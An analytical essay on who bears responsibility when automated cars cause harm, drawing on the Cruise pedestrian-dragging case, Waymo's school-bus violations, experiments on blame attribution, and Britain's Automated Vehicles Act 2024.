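At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both cars crossed the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her without braking. Its driver later fled. The police considered that driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian.

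The timeline below follows Exponent's reconstruction, measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
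| 0.23 | Braking | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Moving off | It begins to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Moving | Traction control reacts as she resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | Moving | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The robotaxi stops for good |

### Tracking before the first impact

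Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It estimated that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking would have taken at least another 1.1 seconds. So even a driver who saw the Nissan hit her would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop but would have had only 2.9.

Software can react faster than a human driver. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. So it would have stopped short of her if it had begun braking at any time in the 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even with a response to the first. The software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent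 with a collision between them, but in planning its own route it considered only whether either of them would get in its way, not what might happen if they collided.

The evidence on tracking is therefore mixed for this phase. The car responded to something in its lane, but it was already losing the ability to identify the object and slowed by only half a mile per hour before the impact. It did not respond to the collision beside it, which was a good reason to slow down regardless of where the woman landed. Another Cruise car would presumably not have responded to the collision either, but a careful person might also have failed to do so.

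### A safety rule that caused a second injury

How Cruise's software responded to a collision depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had made contact. A frontal collision with a person triggered an emergency stop. The software classified a side impact as less severe and pulled the car over to the outermost lane. Pulling over had a sensible purpose, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash.

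The woman was lying so close to the front of the robotaxi that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car, registered a side impact and pulled over. Exponent identified this misjudgement as the root cause of the second movement. A map error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane but the edge of that lane was mislabelled, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. The software's trouble classifying her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a person.

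The failure of tracking is much clearer here than in the first impact. Cruise's designers had recognised that a car should sometimes stay where it is and had provided for that. But the provision depended on an estimate of where the impact had occurred, and nothing in the next few seconds corrected the estimate. A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

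With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed put because it was in the right lane, though an observer might have concluded that it was responding to the woman underneath. The software ordered the final stop because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, again not in response to her. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since its programming allowed it to continue for up to 100 feet or a full block, but a mechanical fault could have stopped it in the same way.

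Exponent thought an alert and attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Not every driver meets that standard, and the Nissan's driver had not. Still, a person in the driver's seat could have made much more difference to the second phase than to the first.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems. It said the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and that new software would have kept the car stationary. The whole fleet therefore had the defect, so the crash is good evidence about tracking even though it is a single case.

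### Designers, remote staff and executives

The idea of a control gap does not fit this crash well, because it assumes a person who is supposed to step in. Cruise's design did not call for one, and the car set off again within two seconds of hitting the pedestrian, which left anyone outside it almost no time to intervene before it moved. Any responsibility for the pull-over must lie with people who made decisions before that night.

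The designers are the obvious candidates for tracing. Whoever decided that a car should stay still after hitting a person head-on understood why moving would be dangerous. Tracing depends on whether they also knew, or could have found out, that the car might misjudge the position of somebody lying against its bumper. A test with a dummy on the ground might have revealed this. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent set out to discover what the designers knew. Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators and left its safety processes for engineers to assess, while Exponent investigated the crash and excluded Cruise's wider safety systems and culture. Their reports show almost hour by hour what Cruise's managers learned after the crash, but very little about what its engineers understood beforehand. The NTSB had at least examined safety management at Uber after the Tempe crash.

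Cruise also had remote assistance staff in Arizona. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts, because one declined an interview and the other did not reply. If the notes are right, remote staff may have known what was happening as it happened, but they had only a few seconds to act.

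Cruise was not consistent about the role of remote assistance. Notes from the next morning include a proposed explanation that remote assistance had classed the crash as minor and that the car was designed to pull over in response. Two weeks later, Cruise told California officials that the car had decided on its own to move. Exponent's findings support the later version, because they attribute the pull-over to the software, which had classified the crash as a side impact.

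The executives learned of the dragging on 3 October. At a meeting that began at 12:40 p.m., engineers and safety staff presented their analysis and asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of pedestrians, including any under a car. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". They had some grounds for this decision, because Cruise's cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But two people with authority over the fleet now knew that its cars might drag a pedestrian. If another robotaxi had dragged somebody during the next three weeks, it would have been fairly easy to trace responsibility to them, but they learned of the danger too late for the same reasoning to apply to the crash that did happen.

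### What Cruise told the regulators

An engineer had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 that morning, and staff discussed it at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people. Cruise then briefed several agencies. It planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and wait for questions, letting the video "speak for itself".

| Agency | Briefing on 3 October | Later disclosure | Consequence |
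|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed before the second movement, and nobody mentioned it | Full video that afternoon; its required crash reports left out the dragging until 3 November | $1.5 million penalty |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Most Cruise staff said they played the full video, with connection problems; the DMV said it ended at the first stop | Full video on 13 October | Suspension of driverless permits |
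| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A telephone call that left out the dragging | Full video on 19 October | $112,500 penalty |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies | The full video played properly, and officials asked about the movement | None needed | None |

The city officials noticed that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. A Cruise employee also seeing the video for the first time compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". The video could evidently convey the facts, but when it failed, employees who knew what it should have shown did not describe what was missing, although notes from preparing for the NHTSA meeting record a company lawyer's view that the movement was the "Biggest issue candidly". Quinn Emanuel also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed. Meanwhile, Cruise's communications staff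 kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, even after senior members of the team knew this was false.

NHTSA also required a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal wrote it and later said he had not known about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to lawyers who had attended that morning's meeting with NHTSA, and nobody discussed adding the dragging to it. A week later, he reported that there were no updates.

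The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon paused its driverless cars everywhere. Vogt resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The CPUC accused the company of failing to give it a full account for 15 days. Cruise agreed to pay the maximum penalty of $7,500 for each day, Claims Journal (2024) reported. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, added a $1.5 million penalty and required Cruise to report on its operations, software changes and traffic violations for at least two years.

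In November 2024, Cruise reached a criminal settlement with federal prosecutors. The company admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met their conditions for three years.

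The company's admission went further than Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The firm had not interviewed the regulators, but it reasonably argued that a company trying to hide the dragging was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video the same day. The admission does not settle what any particular employee intended, because the defendant was a company and the admission, like Vasquez's guilty plea, was part of a negotiated agreement.

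### Responsibility for the crash and for the account of it

The three financial penalties totalled about $2.1 million and all concerned Cruise's reporting, not the dragging of the pedestrian. Only the DMV's suspension covered both, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's omission as separate grounds.

Different people may have been responsible for the dragging and for Cruise's incomplete account of it. The lawyers and government affairs staff who briefed officials had not designed the collision software, and its designers may never have spoken to a regulator. If Cruise had described the dragging fully on the morning of 3 October, responsibility for the dragging would have been the same.

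People who conceal something presumably expect others to blame them for it, so concealment can be evidence for the second part of tracing. But the relief that some employees reportedly felt shows, at most, what they understood the day after the crash, not what anyone understood while designing the car.

Concealment can still make a later crash more likely. The DMV said Cruise's omission had hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe, and the cars were still carrying passengers at the time. If one had dragged a second pedestrian that month, whoever had withheld the information from the DMV would have shared responsibility for that crash.

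### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Remote staff had a more active role in the second driverless case. Since 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children, mainly in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. Most of the recorded incidents were traffic violations without a crash. Waymo reported no collisions when it recalled the cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

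Waymo's December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the defect could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo said it had finished installing on 17 November, before filing the recall.

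An incident on 12 January 2026 shows one way a car could still pass a school bus after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin. The bus was loading children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

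The software alone came closer to tracking the reason to wait than the car and the agent did together. It had stopped the car and sent the agent a query about the right thing, but the agent's mistake led the car to drive on. Involving a person can therefore weaken meaningful human control if that person makes worse decisions than the software or if the software relies too heavily on the person's answers. The other drivers' behaviour also makes the incident poor evidence that robotaxis are worse than people at stopping for buses.

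### Whether one answer is enough for tracing

The Michigan agent gave the car information but did not drive it. The first part of tracing requires the agent to be in a position to understand what the car would do with the answer. If the software weighed a "No" against what its own sensors detected, a mistake might do little harm. If the software accepted the "No" without checking it, the agent was in effect deciding whether a car should drive past children boarding a bus. The second part requires the agent to be in a position to see that others might reasonably hold them responsible for the result, which is harder if the work feels like labelling pictures.

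The newer version of tracing also requires the agent to have a good enough view and enough time to answer properly. The NTSB's preliminary report does not describe what the agent could see, how long the reply took or what training Waymo had provided. An agent who had a clear live view and knew that "No" would release the car could meet the condition with that one word, but one who saw a poor image and did not know what the answer was for would be more like a passer-by giving directions.

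Somebody at Waymo also decided that a single answer from an agent could set a stopped car moving. That person was in a much better position to understand the system than the agent was, and could have required a second opinion or made the car wait whenever its sensor data conflicted with the agent's answer. If the inquiry concentrates on the wrong answer, the agent, who was more than a thousand miles from the bus, could end up in the moral crumple zone. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

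Remote assistance seems to have worked better after an actual crash that month. On 23 January, a Waymo hit a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Cruise's car had pulled over without waiting for anyone. But the Santa Monica case was easier because the student had got up and walked away, and one good response does not show that a Waymo would always wait.

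### Where the investigations stand

The violations continued after the recall. By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026), and Audacy reported that the NTSB was looking into another on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

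A query does not establish that the remedy failed. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school bus citations since March. The NTSB had not announced a probable cause by early December.

Repeated violations can reveal more about tracking than a single crash, especially since cameras on Austin's buses recorded them whether or not anyone was hurt. But nobody has published how many times Waymo's cars waited correctly, so the failure rate is unknown. The same violation may also have different causes, because a car may fail to recognise a bus, or recognise it but obey a mistaken agent.

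The school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to or from school. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused Austin's request, and he asks how a company should decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking the law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Whoever refused the request had been told about the violations and could have taken the cars off the road for a few hours a day. That person is a stronger candidate for tracing than the agent in Michigan, just as Cruise's executives became stronger candidates once they decided to keep their fleet running.

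## Experiments on whom people blame after a crash

Investigators and jurors study one crash in great detail, so it is hard to tell which fact led them to blame someone. Experimenters instead describe an invented crash to several hundred people in a few sentences and change one detail at a time. In the experiment that most directly tested whether blame follows control under partial automation, people did not blame a driver less when the driver had little chance of preventing the crash.

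### Robyn and the Robocar

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 licensed drivers through the research website Prolific for their study *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They excluded 12 who failed attention checks, and the remaining 238 had a median age of 25. Each read one of five versions of a story about a driver, Robyn, whose partially automated "Robocar" had driven without trouble for a long time. The car then encountered a situation it could not handle and prompted Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

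In one version, Robyn was paying full attention. In the others, Robyn was distracted for a shorter or longer time, either by choice (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or unintentionally (thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday). Participants used 100-point scales to rate how aware Robyn was, whether Robyn could take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the Robocar and its manufacturer each were for the accident.

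Participants understood that distraction reduces a driver's awareness. The published coefficients imply that they rated the awareness of the driver, Robyn, at about 81 on average when attentive, 38 after a short distraction and 31 after a long one. Participants who rated Robyn as less aware also tended to rate Robyn as less able to take control, but ability had no significant effect on responsibility. In the statistical model, the driver's baseline responsibility was about 78 points, the manufacturer's was 56 points lower and the vehicle's was 65 points lower. Participants held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one, whether or not Robyn had chosen the distraction, and did not shift blame to the manufacturer when Robyn was less able to act.

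The result does not rule out an effect of ability. At the edge of the model's 99 percent confidence interval, a driver who was 50 points less able would receive about 12 points less responsibility, which is still small compared with the gap between driver and manufacturer.

A bigger weakness is that Beckers and colleagues never varied ability on its own. Robyn became less able only by becoming distracted, which many people consider a fault in itself. No version included an attentive driver who had too little time to react, which would have been the clearest test of a control gap. The comparison of short and long distractions may also be unreliable, because the article's table describes the long daydream as lasting "a few seconds".

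Participants' explanations were mostly about the driver's duties. They expected Robyn to supervise the car and know what the manual required, and some pointed out that using such a car was voluntary. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react, and those few held the driver less responsible. Of the 250 recruits, 201 had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car.

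### When the person and the car both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and six co-authors had already compared blame for people and machines. In most of their stories, a car kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver monitors and can override the primary driver. Either could be a person or a machine, so one arrangement resembled Tesla's Autopilot and another resembled a system that corrects a human driver.

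In a case called a missed intervention, the primary driver keeps to a course that will kill a pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both have made a mistake. Participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but the size of the difference varied widely.

| Study | Participants in the analysis | Type of story | Extra points of blame for the human (out of 100) |
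|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Imitation news article | 2.6 |

In the first three studies, the figures combine ratings of blame with ratings of how much each driver caused the death. The first study also showed that the machine was blamed less when it shared control with a person. When the machine was the primary driver, it received 68 points if another machine was monitoring it and 57 if a person was, although it did the same thing in both cases.

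The last row supports a more modest conclusion than the article's title. Participants in the fifth study, the only one with a nationally representative American sample, blamed both the human and the machine heavily, giving the machine about 66 points and the human less than three points more.

Blame shifts to the machine in a bad intervention, when a human driver is on a safe course and the machine swerves into the pedestrian. Whoever swerved received about 64 more points of blame in the first study and 58 in the second, with no reliable difference between people and machines. This result follows from a theory that ties blame to control, but also from a simpler theory that people blame whoever made the mistake.

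Awad and Levine expected juries to be biased towards excusing carmakers when both car and driver fail, and suggested that federal rules might be needed to set safety standards. The Miami verdict against Tesla matches that prediction only partly at best, since the jury blamed the driver more than Tesla but did not excuse the company.

### Newer studies and driverless cars

Later experiments do not show a consistent bias in favour of machines. Liu and Du found that people blamed a semi-autonomous car's automation and its manufacturer more than its driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied cases in which a person and a machine acted independently. In their first two studies, participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, and this effect did not differ between people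 and machines.

In January 2026, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* that British participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre, crossing solid white lines to avoid a danger or keep traffic moving. Some of the disagreement between studies may arise because Zhang and colleagues compared a self-driving car with a human-driven one, whereas Awad and Levine compared a person and a machine sharing control of one car. This difference cannot explain Liu and Du's result, which also concerned shared control.

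People blame the person inside a car less when the car needs no driver. Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020), in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, asked 396 participants about collisions with pedestrians. The participants placed little blame on users of fully autonomous cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that people held the human less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the human had less control.

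*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants. The experiments compared how responsible people held the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi after the same injury to a pedestrian. None of the three could control the car, yet participants held both users of driverless cars more responsible than the taxi passenger, because they expected these users to foresee the possible harm, not because they thought the users had more control.

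Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues also found, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, that people blame a human more when that person could in theory have taken control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight outside driving, ratings of the overseer's responsibility changed when only one action was available, but did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. People may pay more attention to whether there was any alternative than to how usable it was. This would help explain why they blamed Robyn, who always had a steering wheel.

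*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, November 2026) reports a survey of 34 staff at one Japanese fire station. The staff imagined ambulances whose crews did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency drive, 21 held the crew most responsible, eight chose the system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For an emergency drive, 19 still chose the crew. The sample is small, and the questionnaire did not say how the crash happened or whether anyone could have prevented it. But because the respondents were judging people who do the same job as they do, a strong sense of professional duty is a more likely explanation than a wish to blame outsiders.

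The newest evidence suggests that people can still be blamed when their role involves no driving. It does not support a general rule that people favour drivers or machines.

Blaming a machine raises a further problem in court, because a machine cannot pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 American mock jurors invented cases about harm from generative AI. Just over a third assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that the system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they moved some of its share to the user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed it. The study did not test cars, but jurors who blame an automated car might do the same.

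### Whether the driver deserves the blame

These experiments show how people attribute responsibility, but they cannot show who deserves blame, because most people could be wrong about that. Beckers and colleagues argue that their participants were wrong. They adopt the principle that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome, and conclude that drivers face a "culpability gap", by which they mean that drivers receive too much blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci used the term differently.

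The newer version of the tracing condition supports their complaint. If Robyn could not have taken over in time, Robyn could not fulfil the role and so did not meet the condition at the moment of the crash, regardless of how many people say otherwise. Blaming Robyn can also hide the failure of tracing, because once the public has someone to blame, it has less reason to ask whether anyone could have prevented the crash. A moral crumple zone could form this way without any effort by the manufacturer.

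The principle that responsibility should match ability is too simple, though. It would excuse a drunk driver, who has very little ability to avoid a crash. Applying it here also means comparing ratings on two scales that measure different things, and 40 points of ability are not equivalent to 40 points of responsibility. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility broadly, covering legal, causal, moral and role responsibility, so a participant who gave Robyn 90 points may have meant only that watching the road was Robyn's job.

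### The earlier choice to use automation

The participants who mentioned voluntary choice had a reasonable reply to the charge of unfairness, which was that Robyn chose to use the system, even though Robyn may have been helpless at the end. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one user made a similar point about passengers, reasoning that an accident "would not have happened" if they had not chosen the ride. Some of the automated-vehicle experts in *All things equal* thought the car should protect people outside it even if doing so harms its occupant, because the occupant "has decided to take the risk of traveling" and a person walking nearby has not.

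This reply traces responsibility back to an earlier decision, as with the drunk driver. It succeeds only if the driver knew, or could have known, that the system could fail and leave very little time to respond. The driver must also have been able to know that supervising the system would weaken their attention, even if they intended to watch, and that others would expect them to step in. They must also have had a reasonable alternative, which for most drivers is to drive the car themselves.

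Knowledge about attention is the hardest of these to establish. Almost every driver knows how alcohol affects driving. Beckers and colleagues' participants knew that distraction makes a driver less able to respond, but few of them mentioned that automation makes distraction more likely, and the researchers suspect that the public is unaware of this. Drivers who read in a manual that they must stay alert do not learn from it how hard that will be. At Uber, Vasquez had learned much more about supervising automation than someone learns when picking up a hire car at an airport.

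Even when the reply succeeds, it justifies less blame than Robyn received. It makes the driver responsible for taking a risk, but drivers who used the same system in the same way and got home safely took that risk too. Philosophers disagree about whether the unlucky driver deserves more blame than the others, a problem they call moral luck. The reply also applies to the manufacturer, which chose to sell the system and probably knew far more about its failures. Earlier choices alone therefore cannot justify giving the driver 56 points more blame than the manufacturer.

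The reply is even weaker for a robotaxi passenger, who has no duty to watch the road and usually knows little about the software. Anyone can foresee that a robotaxi might hit somebody, but the same is true of an ordinary taxi. Choosing the robotaxi would be a fault only if the passenger had reason to think it was more dangerous.

### Written stories and known outcomes

People may judge an invented crash differently from a real one. Awad and Levine reply that the studies showing large differences between hypothetical and real cases mostly concern what people would do themselves, rather than how they judge others. They accept that news coverage and emotional details could change the results. A written story also reduces a long period of supervision to a sentence, so readers do not experience the boredom that makes the driver's task difficult. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful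 Human Control* (2026) examines drivers' own sense of responsibility, which may differ from readers' judgments.

The way researchers ask for ratings can also affect how much blame people assign. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a study of how people blame authorities and their subordinates, notes that rating two parties together may encourage people to compare them. Participants might blame either party more if they rated it alone. Beckers and colleagues asked every participant about the driver, the car and the manufacturer, so the large gaps between the ratings may partly reflect this kind of comparison.

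Participants also knew about the crash before they judged anyone. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). They may also judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Zhang and colleagues explain that when something unusual precedes a bad outcome, people easily imagine how events could have gone differently, which can increase blame. According to *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, people imagine that an automated car's occupant had more control even when the car was not at fault.

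Participants who know about the crash can easily imagine Robyn looking up in time. Neither Beckers and colleagues nor Awad and Levine included a version in which the driver behaved identically and nobody crashed, so their results cannot show how much the outcome increased the blame. This problem affects comparisons between versions less. In Zhai, Wang and Liu's taxi experiments, for example, every participant knew about the same injury, so hindsight alone would not explain why they judged the passengers differently.

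Like the participants in these experiments, jurors and crash investigators know the outcome, so hindsight can distort their judgements about tracing too. Records made before the drive are more reliable evidence because nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcome.

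## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and responsibility assigned in advance

After the American crashes, courts and agencies had to work out who should be held responsible for the driving. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government will instead name a responsible company in a public register before it allows a self-driving car onto the road. The person in the driving seat will usually be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on regulations that ministers have not yet made, and no car can qualify before 2027.

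### A company that answers for the driving

To qualify, a car must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally in the places and conditions that its authorisation specifies. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings to intervene immediately. Partial automation cannot qualify, because it needs a driver who watches the road. If the Key Largo crash had happened in Britain with the Act fully in force, McGee would legally have been the driver and had no immunity.

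For cars not authorised as self-driving, the Act deals mainly with marketing. A business commits an offence if its promotions are likely to confuse people about whether such a car can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers can also reserve particular words for authorised cars, so they could restrict a name like "Autopilot".

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, describes the entity as a company or individual that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. It must be competent, of good repute and financially sound, and it has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to meet the standard.

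For cars that need nobody inside who could drive, the Act adds a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. One company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity. If they are separate companies, the government cannot penalise the self-driving entity for a traffic violation that appears to be caused entirely by the operator's breach of its licensing rules.

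That exception could matter in a case like the Waymo and school bus incident in Austin, because a self-driving entity might try to blame the operator that employed the remote agent. But the Department for Transport thinks that remote assistance should not be safety-critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. On that view, software that simply obeyed a mistaken agent would be part of the cause.

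When a car does something questionable while driving itself, officials will ask whether a human driver who did the same thing would have committed an offence. They must assume that nothing can be proved about this imaginary driver's state of mind, so the test covers offences that the driving alone can establish, such as speeding. Officials can then order the entity to change something, compensate road users or pay a penalty. They can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation after a single violation. Injured people will not have to wait for this process, because under a 2018 Act the insurer compensates victims if the car caused the accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

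### The user-in-charge

Other self-driving features will need somebody who can take over. That person is the driver until the feature is switched on, then becomes the "user-in-charge". According to the Department for Transport, users-in-charge must hold a driving licence and stay awake, sober and in the driving seat, but they do not have to watch the road. They will be able to use the car's built-in screen but not a mobile phone.

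A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives itself. This immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or the user's decision to leave the car parked somewhere. Users lose it if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the self-driving feature works outside its authorised conditions. It is also an offence to switch the feature on if it would be obvious to a careful and competent user that the car was in a dangerous state.

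The car asks the user to take over by issuing a "transition demand", which starts a transition period. The regulations must aim to ensure that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. During this period, the car must continue to drive safely and legally. At the end of the period, it must alert the user again and deal safely with any failure to respond.

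The Act does not set the length of the period. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires at least 10 seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A broader UN regulation, still in draft when the department published its call for evidence, left manufacturers to justify their own figure.

### One collision at different moments

Suppose a car driving itself at 40 mph towards roadworks gives its user 10 seconds to take over. It covers about 180 metres in that time. If the car hits a cyclist, the legal result depends on when the collision happens.

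| Moment of the collision | Person in the driving seat | Self-driving entity |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds before the demand, while the user is reading | Immune | Answers for any traffic violation |
| Four seconds into the period, before the user takes control | Immune | Answers for any traffic violation |
| Six seconds into the period, one second after the user takes control | Immune only if the car's earlier driving led to the collision and no careless driving by the user contributed to it | Answers for any violation before the handover |
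| Three seconds after the period ends, while the car is stopping as the rules require | Can be prosecuted as the driver | Can still answer for a violation if the feature is on |
| Three seconds after the period ends, because the car has not dealt safely with the user's failure to respond | Immune | Answers for breaking the rules and for any violation |

The third row covers a control gap. If the car hands over control when it is already heading for the cyclist, and a careful and competent driver could not have avoided him, the user is not criminally liable for hitting him. This rule would have protected Robyn, the invented driver in the blame experiment, better than public opinion would, provided that Robyn's car had been authorised.

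Users who ignore the demand lose their immunity but are not automatically guilty. The Act treats them as drivers but does not attribute the car's movements to them. A court would have to judge the user in the fourth row as a driver who sat at the wheel and did nothing. That would probably be at least careless driving, unless the user had a good explanation such as sudden illness.

Users who claim immunity must prove that they were in charge rather than driving, and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue that the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A second or two could decide the case, but a user who was reading will probably not know exactly when the car issued the demand and will depend on the car's records.

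The length of the transition period is the weakest part of this scheme. The department asked for evidence on how safely people resume driving after disengaging, and on whether users need special training. It evidently had not settled how much time is enough. If 10 seconds is too short for some people to understand the road ahead, the law could hold them responsible for failing to do something they were unable to do. Those users would not meet the newer version of the tracing condition.

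### The law in December 2026

No car can be authorised until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament on 17 June that the government was consulting on a draft and expected to submit the final statement in 2027. The consultation closed on 9 September. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), the minister told a parliamentary committee to expect the full framework by late 2027.

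As of early December 2026, nobody in Britain has been a user-in-charge and no court has tested the immunity. But cars with automated driving systems are already carrying passengers in London, where Wayve, a British developer, and Uber have launched a supervised taxi service, as Wilson (2026) reports in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*. If a supervisor is watching the road and ready to intervene, the car is not travelling autonomously in the Act's sense. The supervisor is in much the same position as Vasquez in Tempe.

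### Investigators who do not assign blame

The Act also requires the government to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised cars. Their main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of harm, and it is "no part of that purpose" to establish blame or liability. They can also investigate near misses that could have caused damage. Their recommendations will not be binding. Britain already has similar branches for air, rail and marine accidents.

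Inspectors will be able to search premises (usually with a warrant), seize equipment and require people to hand over information. They will also be able to insist on interviewing a suspect before the police do. Anyone who obstructs or knowingly misleads them will commit an offence.

An inspector's report may include findings from which readers could infer blame, but may not express an opinion on blame. The Act lets ministers make regulations on whether the reports, and the information and physical evidence behind them, are admissible in court, but ministers had not settled those rules when the department called for evidence. In the United States, federal law already bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

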